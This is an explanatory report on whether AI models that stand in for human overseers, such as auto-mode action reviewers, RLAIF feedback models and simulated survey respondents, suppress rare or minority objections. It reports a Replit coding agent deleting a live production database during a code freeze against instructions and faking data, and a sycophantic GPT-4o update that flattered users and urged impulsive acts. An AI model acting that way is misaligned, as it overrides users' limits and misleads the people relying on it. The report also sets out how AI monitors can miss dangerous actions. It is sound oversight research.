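# Do simulated human overseers suppress rare but critical objections?

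## How AI models stand in for human overseers

Human oversight of AI means that people judge what an AI system produces or does, and their judgment can change the outcome. An overseer may be a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers during its training, or a user who approves the commands of an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites). Developers now give much of this work to other AI models, which cost less and do not tire. This report calls any model that does a human overseer's work a stand-in. In experiments where models answer surveys in place of people, the models tend to give too few of the answers that only a minority of people give. If stand-ins share this tendency, they might fail to raise a rare but critical objection.

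An AI model can take a user's place in approving or denying a coding agent's actions. For example, a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of versions of a program's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by a pattern in their names, and proposes a command that would delete them. Ordinarily the agent would wait for the user to click "approve" or "deny", but here a second model reads the request and the proposed command and decides instead. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from a log of real incidents, the right decision is to block the command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. After the refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

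AI models now routinely review agents' actions in place of people. Anthropic made auto mode the default on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI's Codex offers a similar Auto-review. Few reviews end in an objection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 needed approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused 7.

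### What overseers do

Overseers rate and compare an AI's outputs, and approve or stop its actions. Rating means giving a single output a score or a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Comparing means choosing between two outputs. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers left the pairs people couldn't compare out of the data. Comparisons are poorly suited to recording objections, since a person can say which output is less bad but not that both are unacceptable.

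Approval comes before an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes three common arrangements: the user approves each action, a model reviews each action, or the user writes standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") in advance. To stop an action, the overseer must watch and step in. In an experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while a program learned to play an Atari game, and replaced any catastrophic move with a safe one before it took effect.

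An objection is a judgment that an output is unacceptable or that an action should stop. An intervention is an objection that a person or program acts on.

### Simulators, imitators and AI reviewers

A simulator is a model prompted to answer as a given person or group would. A typical prompt, from *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), tells a model to role-play a user of a stated gender, race, age and education and to rate an AI assistant's response as that user. Other simulators work from a person's past judgments. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues collected 100 judgments per task from each trained annotator. They put up to eight of one annotator's judgments into a prompt, sometimes with that person's spoken reasons, and had the model predict how the same annotator would judge a new pair of answers.

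An imitator learns from records of what human overseers did. Saunders and colleagues recorded every move that a game-playing program proposed and whether the human overseer blocked it. After about four and a half hours of play, they trained an image classifier, named the Blocker, on these records, and it took over from the person for the rest of the training. The Blocker relied on these examples rather than a written rule about what counts as a catastrophe.

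An AI reviewer applies instructions or principles itself rather than predicting anyone's verdict. The model behind Claude Code's auto mode is an example. Its prompt contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, and guidance on how to tell whether the user authorised an action.

These differences affect how each kind of stand-in can go wrong. A simulator misjudges its subject when it approves something that person would have refused. An imitator learns from records of a human overseer's decisions, so if the overseer had almost nothing to block, it has almost no examples of blocking to learn from. An AI reviewer may fail because its instructions are flawed or because it misunderstands the case, and its agreement with the average person is at best indirect evidence that it is doing well.

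Real systems do not always fit neatly into one category. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built an assistant that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. Its prompt describes the user's age, education, gender and attitude to privacy, as a simulator's would, but the assistant also draws on a program trained on the recorded choices of many users. AI reviewers may also judge as a particular group of people would, even without instructions to do so. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examines whether a model given no demographic profile tends toward the judgments of some default group.

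### Training on human feedback and on AI feedback

The stand-ins described so far mostly act on one output or command at a time. Others shape a model during training, so their verdicts affect everything the model later does. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a score, and changes to score higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to a language model in three steps.

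1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained an existing model to produce similar ones.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
3. The first model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

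In the third step, the reward model scores the answers in the contractors' place, imitating the judgments it learned from their rankings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) also notes that the reward in RLHF comes from an AI model and not from immediate human oversight.

The usual mathematics of the reward model is short. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to people's choices:

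P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. If nine raters in ten prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap is about 2.2 points in A's favour. The tenth rater's disagreement narrows the gap, but the reward model cannot store that rater's reason separately. Because the scores are imperfect, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its state before the third step, so that it does not drift toward answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

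Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses this same process but replaces the human comparisons with a model's. Bai and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, which uses a short list of written principles in place of much of the raters' work. They began with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. The model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answers using a principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

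In the AI feedback stage, the new model produced two answers to each prompt. A feedback model received both answers, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and a multiple-choice question about which answer was better. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. This involves some simulation, but of an ideal speaker rather than a rater whose verdict anyone could check. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then proceeded as in RLHF. People still wrote the principles and a few worked examples, but they supplied no labels for harm.

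When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. Bai and colleagues obtained better behaviour by limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent, but this meant that a near-certain verdict against an answer entered the training data as a 60–40 preference, the same as a much milder one.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared training on AI feedback (RLAIF) with training on human feedback (RLHF). A labelling model read two answers and gave each a probability of being the better one. Because the order of the answers affected its choice, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71 percent of the time, and preferred the RLHF model's 73 percent of the time. The difference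 was not statistically significant. On prompts that tested for harm, evaluators rated 88 percent of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, against 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

These results are evidence against any simple claim that AI feedback makes models less safe. But they are averages that weight every response equally. If one method had lost an objection that matters in one conversation out of a thousand, neither the win rate nor the harmless rate would have changed enough to reveal the loss.

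In standard RLAIF, the reward model imitates an AI reviewer, so two stand-ins, the reviewer and the reward model, separate the human principles from the model in training. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without the reward model, in which the labelling model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Related forms of direct scoring have since spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a move from AI preference labels toward rubrics, written lists of criteria that a model checks an answer against. In *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, one model scores another's answers to health questions by rubric, and the scores serve as the reward. Written principles also remain in use. Anthropic (2026) says the later training of its recent models aims for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution.

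### Sensitivity and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well an overseer objects. Sensitivity is the share of objectionable cases that the overseer objects to. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it objects to. In the invented example below, an overseer reviews 1,000 actions, 20 of which should be stopped.

| | Objectionable actions | Acceptable actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
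| Overseer objects | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Overseer lets pass | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The overseer objects to 15 of the 20 objectionable actions, a sensitivity of 75 percent, and to 49 of the 980 acceptable ones, a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It is right about 946 of the 1,000 actions. An overseer that approved everything would be right about 980 and would stop nothing. Overall accuracy is therefore misleading when objectionable cases are rare. The number of objections is also misleading, because a stand-in that objects less often than a person may be raising fewer false alarms.

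Both rates need a standard for what is truly objectionable. Wu and colleagues took each user's own recorded decisions as the standard. Their assistant predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, but it granted 15.2 percent of the requests that the user had refused, which puts its sensitivity to refusals at 84.8 percent. With no record of the user's past choices, it granted 30.6 percent of them. (The study reports these errors as false positives, because it treats permission as the positive outcome. Anthropic uses the same term for the opposite error, a harmless action that its classifier blocks.)

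Yan instead set the standard beforehand, counting 7 of the 18 actions in a simulated day as going beyond the user's request. Among participants who had written standing rules, 148 such actions went ahead, and the participants had approved 133 of them. What people approve can differ widely from what they ought to approve, so a stand-in's score depends on which one the researcher compares it with.

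### From missing opinions to missing objections

The case against stand-ins runs from surveys to oversight in four premises:

1. Models that answer as people would give too few minority answers.
2. The same loss affects interventions as well as opinions.
3. Some of the lost interventions are critical, meaning that their loss costs far more than a needless interruption would.
4. Nothing later in the process restores them.

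Automated oversight and RLAIF therefore lose critical objections, meaning objections that a human overseer would have raised but the AI stand-in does not. If the human would also have allowed the action, the stand-in has still failed, but the failure doesn't count as a lost objection.

The first premise could be wrong because the shortage of minority answers may occur only with particular models or ways of asking. Some minority answers in real surveys also come from careless clicks, so a model that leaves them out is not always wrong about what people think.

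The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which makes two leaps. The first is from opinions to verdicts on actions. People disagree about taxes, but nearly everyone may object to a command that would erase a company's customer records. In that case, a pull toward the majority answer would make a simulator more likely to raise the objection. The second leap is from simulators to every kind of stand-in. An AI reviewer does not predict what people would answer, so whatever makes minority answers rarer in a simulated survey may not affect its reviews. Its developers can also tell it to lean toward refusal, as Anthropic does in the quick first check of auto mode.

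The third premise is uncertain, because the missing objections might be mostly trivial or mistaken, and the gravest dangers might be the easiest to recognise. But if the worst cases are ones that no rule or record foresaw, they might be the hardest to recognise, and the missing objections might be important and correct.

The fourth premise leaves out the other safeguards around a stand-in. Agents often work inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do, and developers test models before release and mix human labels into AI feedback. These safeguards make up for a missing objection only if they catch what the stand-in let through, and some cannot. Auto mode, for example, asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, but this cannot catch a dangerous command that the reviewing model approved.

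## Rare, minority and critical objections are different things

An objection can be rare because the kind of case that provokes it seldom occurs, or because few people object when it does. Simulated surveys can show how models treat answers that few people give, but not how models handle unusual cases or how much harm results when an objection is lost.

### Definitions and examples

Let f be the share of an overseer's cases that are of a given kind, and p the share of people who would object to such a case if they read it and understood its context. Let L be the loss if nobody prevents the harm, and C the loss from an interruption.

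- A rare-case objection has a small f and a p well above one half, usually close to 1.
- A minority objection has a small p, whatever f is.
- A critical objection has an L many times larger than C.

No objection can be both a rare-case objection and a minority objection, because p cannot be both large and small. Either can be critical.

An objection to deleting a company's production database (the live one its customers depend on) is both rare and critical. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had explicitly told the agent not to alter any code, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Few actions carry this kind of risk. Anthropic's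 *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 actions by agents and put the irreversible ones at 0.8 percent, which includes steps as ordinary as emailing a customer. Anthropic rates the harm of deleting rows from a production database at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Nearly everyone would object to that command if they read it, but people often approve requests without reading them. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests for permission, and Anthropic suspects that many of them approve the requests by reflex. Estimates of p should therefore come from people who have considered the case, because counting clicks would underestimate it.

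A remark that only one group recognises as a slur provokes a minority objection. Suppose one person in eight belongs to the group, four in five of its members would object, and nobody else would. Then p, the share of people who would object, is 10 percent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) cites an argument by Fleisig and colleagues that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters.

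Real groups are less united than this example assumes. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that annotators in some groups were mildly more likely to see hate in posts aimed at their own group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that target their own communities, with 100 posts for each of three words. Agreement within the communities ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The words were well-known slurs that some members have reclaimed, so the annotators disagreed about how a writer had used a word, not whether it was a slur. Still, the objectors may be only a small part of the group, which would make p smaller than the group's share of the population.

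A lone complaint that a chatbot's reply sounds too cheerful is also a minority objection. It is not critical if tone is the only problem, because ignoring it does about as little harm as acting on it. This complaint and the objection to the slur can have the same p, even though missing the objection to the slur would do much more harm. The number of objectors is therefore a poor guide to which objections an overseer can safely miss.

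### An overseer with no variance

Suppose an overseer always gives the verdict that most people would give, so it objects when p is above one half and otherwise lets the case pass. Its answers to any one case have no variance. Because this rule does not depend on f, the overseer catches a bad case that occurs once in a million as reliably as one that occurs every day.

In the invented example below, such an overseer reviews 10,000 cases. The table compares it with a perfectly faithful simulator, which answers each case as one randomly chosen person would. The simulator's figures are averages.

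| Kind of case | Number of cases | People who would object | Objections by the faithful simulator | Objections by the majority-verdict overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command that deletes a production database | 10 | 98% | 9.8 | 10 |
| Remark that one group recognises as a slur | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Reply whose tone a few people dislike | 500 | 2% | 10 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9,390 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

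The majority-verdict overseer raises about a third as many objections as the simulator, but it stops every database deletion. The simulator occasionally allows one, because it sometimes answers as one of the 2% of people who would. However, the majority-verdict overseer misses every slur. It would therefore look better than the average person in a test that used only destructive commands, and useless in one that used only contested remarks.

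Entropy measures how divided people are on one question. For a choice between objecting and not objecting, the formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. It is about 0.14 for the database command and about 0.47 for the slur. The majority-verdict overseer reduces both to zero. This improves safety for the database command, where two approvals in a hundred become objections, but reduces it for the slur, where ten objections in a hundred become approvals.

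Real models do not follow this rule exactly, but *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improves simulated answers where people agree and worsens them where people are divided.

A majority-verdict overseer could still distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI model from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers treated harm and agreement as separate dimensions and deliberately chose many borderline requests, but most of the variation in ratings was between requests rather than raters. Features of the requests explained about 27 percent of the variation, and the raters' own traits, taken separately, about 2 percent. An overseer that knew only the average rating of each request would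 do worst on requests of middling to fairly high harm, where the raters disagreed most. One of these asked which objects academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm.

An overseer that gives the majority verdict must predict what most people would say about a case that may not have appeared in its training data. A model trained on many accounts of lost databases may well predict this correctly, while an imitator trained on a few thousand routine approvals may not.

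### What a panel of twenty would catch

A developer could consult a panel of simulated people about each case and look for any objection. If each of n panel members objects independently with probability p, the chance of at least one objection is:

P(at least one objection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the slur, p is 10 percent. The probability that a panel of 20 faithful simulations contains at least one objector is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the simulation lowers p to 1 percent, the probability falls to about 18 percent. If the model always gives the most common answer, it is zero.

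A larger panel can make up for a lower objection rate, but not for a rate of zero. If each simulated person objects 1 percent of the time, the developer would need about 210 of them to get back to an 88 percent chance that at least one objects. For the database command, by contrast, a single faithful simulation objects 98 percent of the time, so the other 19 add almost nothing.

The formula assumes that the panel members err independently. But twenty simulations by one model can all miss the same problems, and then the chance of an objection is lower than the formula gives.

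### Are lone objections mostly noise?

Losing minority objections would matter little if most of them were mistakes. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), dataset builders traditionally assumed that each item had one correct label and treated disagreement as noise to remove. Later research weakened that assumption. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence follows from another, people kept disagreeing as the researchers collected more ratings, which noise alone could not explain. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that methods for estimating annotators' competence usually count consensus as correct, and so risk discarding valid labels from minority groups.

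Some lone objections are mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) traces disagreement about safety to misunderstandings of the task, ambiguity in the written policy, and differences in values. The paper studies 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for the safety of the AI's replies. Some annotators misread the instructions and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the AI had replied safely. Others objected when the AI changed the subject instead of refusing. Experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was good enough, so these annotators had a reasonable case.

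Muhumuza and colleagues looked for signs that people had read social media posts carelessly when labelling them. Three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had highlighted the words that justified their choice. The researchers took the posts on which the labels split between hate speech and offensive, and compared the highlights of people who had chosen different labels. In 58 percent of these pairs, the words both people had marked made up more than half of all the words either had marked. Some pairs had marked exactly the same words. This overlap suggests that the people in these pairs had read the same content but set different thresholds for hate. But the researchers acknowledge that, with only three labels per post, they can't rule out that the person who disagreed with the other two on a particular post had misread it.

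An overseer can act sensibly without knowing which it is. Suppose five raters review an action that has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm. If the harm is real, each rater objects with probability 0.3. If it is not, each objects with probability 0.02. Exactly one of the five objects. By Bayes' rule:

P(one objects, if harmful) = 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.360

P(one objects, if harmless) = 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.092

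P(harmful, given one objection) = (0.01 × 0.360) / (0.01 × 0.360 + 0.99 × 0.092) ≈ 0.038

So about 96 in 100 such objections are false alarms, but an objection still means the chance of harm is 3.8 percent rather than 1 percent. Stopping the action causes a loss of C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. Stopping is right when 0.038 × L is greater than C, or when the loss from the harm is more than about 26 times the loss from the interruption. This threshold depends heavily on how many raters object.

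| Raters who object, out of five | Chance that the action is harmful | Stopping is right if the harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | about 530 interruptions |
| 1 | 3.8% | about 26 interruptions |
| 2 | 45% | about 2 interruptions |

Losing a production database is far more than 26 times as bad for a company as spending a minute asking the user for confirmation, but a reply in an irritating tone is not 26 times as bad as having to rewrite it.

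These numbers depend on how readily the raters object. If they objected to 10 percent of harmless actions instead of 2 percent, a lone objection would leave the chance of harm almost unchanged, at about 1.1 percent. Simulated raters who object less often have the opposite effect. Suppose simulation cuts both of the original rates to a tenth, to 3 percent for harmful actions and 0.2 percent for harmless ones. A lone objection then raises the chance of harm to about 12 percent, so it deserves more attention than a lone human objection. But the chance that anyone on the panel objects to a real danger falls from 83 percent to 14 percent.

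Breast cancer screening offers a real comparison. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the mammograms of 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists independently scored each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), with 2 or more counting as a flag. Screening found cancer in 0.62 percent of all the women, in 1.9 percent (697) of the 35,818 flagged by exactly one radiologist, and in about 16 percent of those flagged by both.

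About 98 in 100 lone flags were therefore wrong, at least by the results of that round of screening. Yet lone flags accounted for 23 percent of the cancers it found. The programme can accept so many false alarms because the two radiologists discuss flagged images before any woman is called back for tests, and bring in a third if they cannot agree. After these discussions, about a quarter of the women with a lone flag returned for tests. An overseer of AI agents can similarly pause an action or ask for another review, and weaker objections are worth acting on when C is smaller.

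A lone objection is worth more when raters object less freely. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes screening in which either radiologist could recall a woman for tests. Among 99,013 women, the second reader recalled 612 whom the first had not, and 82 of them, about 13 percent, were diagnosed with cancer as a result. Recalling a woman is a stronger objection than giving her mammogram a score of 2, which means "probably benign" in Norway.

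### Three ways to suppress an objection

"Suppressing" an objection can mean that the simulated overseers never raise it, that some raise it but are outvoted, or that it is recorded but changes nothing.

When a model shrinks the 10 percent to 1 percent, about 82 panels in 100 contain no objector. The panel's records don't show that an objection is missing, so a developer would discover the loss only by asking people about the same cases. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier findings that models disagree with one another less than people do when they label content for safety. When the researchers had five models label the same responses about drugs and weapons, each pair still disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. One model may therefore raise an objection that another does not.

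An objection can also be raised and then outvoted. The faithful panel of 20 contains at least one objector to the slur 88 percent of the time, but if the developer stops the remark only when 11 or more members object, the panel stops it about seven times in ten million. The voting rule discards the objection even though the simulation is perfect, and a panel of 20 randomly chosen people would do no better under the same rule. Oesterling and colleagues found the same kind of loss among human raters. Most of the demographic groups they studied judged certain conversations unsafe that the overall majority judged safe, and a model trained on majority labels would not learn those judgments.

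An objection can also be overruled in discussion. In the Norwegian data, 117 women received a cancer diagnosis between screenings after at least one radiologist had flagged their mammograms and the concern had been dismissed in discussion. Women whose flags were dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of such a diagnosis compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, so even the dismissed objections carried some information about who was at risk.

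Finally, an objection can reach the people in charge without changing their decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that the company released on April 25, 2025. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against these results and went ahead. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release and called the decision to launch it wrong.

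A critical objection had looked like a complaint about tone. People raised it, and OpenAI had received it before the launch, so replacing AI stand-ins with human testers would not have prevented the loss.

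## What simulated survey respondents leave out

The first premise is that models give too few minority answers when they simulate people. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, where researchers can compare simulated answers with those of thousands of real people. This evidence supports the premise for many models and ways of asking. But some simulations give too many minority answers, and on a few questions the simulated answers match the public's overall percentages about as well as a second poll would.

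### How researchers make a simulated sample

Researchers start with a real survey. They turn one respondent's recorded traits into a short description, called a persona. One persona in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida, a moderate independent with a bachelor's degree and an income of $50,000 to $75,000. The researchers put the persona in a prompt with a question and the permitted answers, and the model picks an answer. They repeat this for every respondent, then compare the simulated percentages with the real ones. Researchers call the simulated respondents a silicon sample or a synthetic sample, and companies that sell the method often call them digital twins.

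Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling by giving GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories based on participants in American surveys. In one test, real and simulated respondents each listed four words to describe a political party, and 2,873 people then guessed which lists a human had written. They judged 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists to be human-written.

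Later work was less encouraging. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 survey questions. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Telling models to answer as members of a group brought their answers only modestly closer to that group's. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers resembled the public's on average but varied less.

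### A wrong mean, too little spread and a missing answer

A simulation can get the average answer wrong, cluster the answers too closely around the average, or leave out an answer that some people give. These errors are easy to confuse. In the invented example below, people rate the harm in a social media post from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and three simulators each make a different one of these errors.

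| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 2.75 | 0.99 |
| Simulator with a wrong mean | 5% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 3.25 | 0.99 |
| Simulator with too little spread | 2% | 30% | 60% | 7% | 1% | 2.75 | 0.65 |
| Simulator with a missing answer | 15% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 0% | 2.75 | 0.99 |

The last simulator matches people exactly on the mean and standard deviation, but it never gives a 5. If a moderator reviewed every post that anyone rated 5, this simulator would never trigger a review. The simulator with the wrong mean would trigger reviews twice as often as people do.

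Real simulations often make more than one of these errors. In June 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,500 American adults whether they would limit local zoning rules to let developers build more homes. Morris had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer as each of them.

| Answer | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
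| Don't know/not sure | 29% | 0% |

A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two columns:

½ × (31 + 2 + 29) = 31 percentage points

For the percentages to match, 31 percent of the simulated people would have to change their answers. The simulation reversed the leading answer and omitted "don't know," which nearly three in ten real people had answered. That omission does not explain the reversal, because among real people who gave an opinion, about 61 percent wanted to keep the rules, compared with 41 percent of the simulated people.

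The prompt's instruction to give the "most likely" answer for the persona may have caused some of the loss. If "don't know" is not the most likely answer for any persona, a model that follows this instruction will never choose it, even if it could correctly estimate how many people are unsure.

### The "Das Man" study

Li and colleagues took their title from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used "das Man" for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. They put two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The questions were about when the law should permit abortion and about policy toward unauthorized immigrants. The models answered as personas defined by sex, race, education and religion, with one persona for each of the 395 combinations of these traits among the survey's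 6,475 respondents. The researchers used the probability that the model assigned to every answer, so their results did not depend on which answer it happened to pick.

The researchers measured disagreement with the variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − (share of the group that gives its most common answer)

A ratio below 0.05 means more than 95 percent of a group agree. On abortion, 40 percent of the real groups were this united, compared with 80 percent of the groups simulated by GPT-4 and by the largest Llama model. On immigration, 30 percent of the real groups were this united, compared with close to 100 percent of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. There was more disagreement in the groups simulated by the smallest Llama model, but it was the least accurate of the four models on abortion.

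The figures for real people probably overstate how much they agree. The survey had only 46 Muslim respondents, for example, and the researchers divided them further by sex, race and education. A group with one respondent is always unanimous. The middle-sized Llama also had 40 percent of its groups below the threshold on abortion, but this does not show that it preserved as much disagreement as real people have.

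An accuracy score can hide the loss of minority answers. Li and colleagues scored each model by the chance that its answer for a group would match a real member's answer. On abortion, a simulator that exactly reproduced every group's real distribution of answers would score 0.70 on average, while one that always gave each group's most common answer would score 0.77, even though it would leave out every minority answer.

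The study also found that GPT-4's most common answer could change when its personas specified more traits. In a real survey, dividing respondents into smaller groups and recombining them does not change the overall result. When the personas specified no traits beyond sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion as a personal choice. When the researchers added religion and combined the groups, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About 50 percent of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23 percent the second.

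Combining these detailed personas can produce more varied answers than asking about "a man" or "a woman", but the added variety may be inaccurate. For women, GPT-4's accuracy on abortion fell from about 0.5 with the simple persona to about 0.35 with the detailed ones. A simulated overseer's verdict could likewise depend on how much detail its prompt includes about the person being simulated.

### Polls that match and polls that miss

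Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. However, its reports include the prompts it used and the questions on which simulation did well.

In the first test, 39 percent of GPT-4o-mini's simulated people approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 42 percent of the real respondents. Across the possible answers, the average error was about 4 percentage points. Other OpenAI models did worse, with errors of up to 23 points. The close overall result hid larger errors that partly cancelled out. The model put disapproval among Black respondents at 85 percent when it was 70 percent, and wrongly simulated about a fifth of the real people who disapproved of Trump as supporters. *Synthetic Data vs Real Human Responses to Your Questions* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports an average error for subgroups of 10 points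 in this test, rising to 30 for the smallest groups.

More information about each person did not reliably help. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) asked GPT-5 to reason step by step and also gave it each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The best setup came within 1 point of the real result on which party people would vote for in Congress, but did worst on Trump's approval. Even with all the extra information, the error on immigration was 11.3 points.

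*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) brings together four experiments, including these two. In the third, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health care, education and technology. The average error was 14.5 points.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to build the strongest simulation they could. Their system, THESEUS, took 1,000 adult citizens from census records. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 earlier interviews assigned each person a party, an ideology, a vote in 2024 and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each person would give every possible answer to each of 16 questions.

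| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether to deport all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Whether to cut social spending, raise taxes or increase the deficit | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about a recent US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

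The first two errors are close to what chance would produce between two real polls of 1,000 people. Both are also on questions that pollsters ask constantly and whose answers party loyalty largely predicts. THESEUS did worse where answers depended on recent news or on subjects many people had not considered.

Increasing the simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't fix the flawed process that generates every simulated person. Combining GPT with Claude, Anthropic's model, also left the overall error almost unchanged. A developer who consults a large panel of simulated overseers could face the same problem.

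THESEUS also made an error that the first premise does not predict. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans leaned too weakly toward their own party's side, so too many of them gave their party's minority answer on questions that divide the parties. Average errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. This may be because separate statistical models assigned party, ideology and past vote, so a simulated person's traits could fit together less well than a real person's.

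The prompt also gave GPT-5.4 target rates for "don't know" answers of 2 to 5 percent on familiar questions and 18 to 35 percent on obscure policy questions. Setting a target rate can restore a missing answer when the researcher already knows roughly how many people give it. The developer of a simulated overseer may have no such figure for objections to a new kind of action.

### Restoring variety without adding noise

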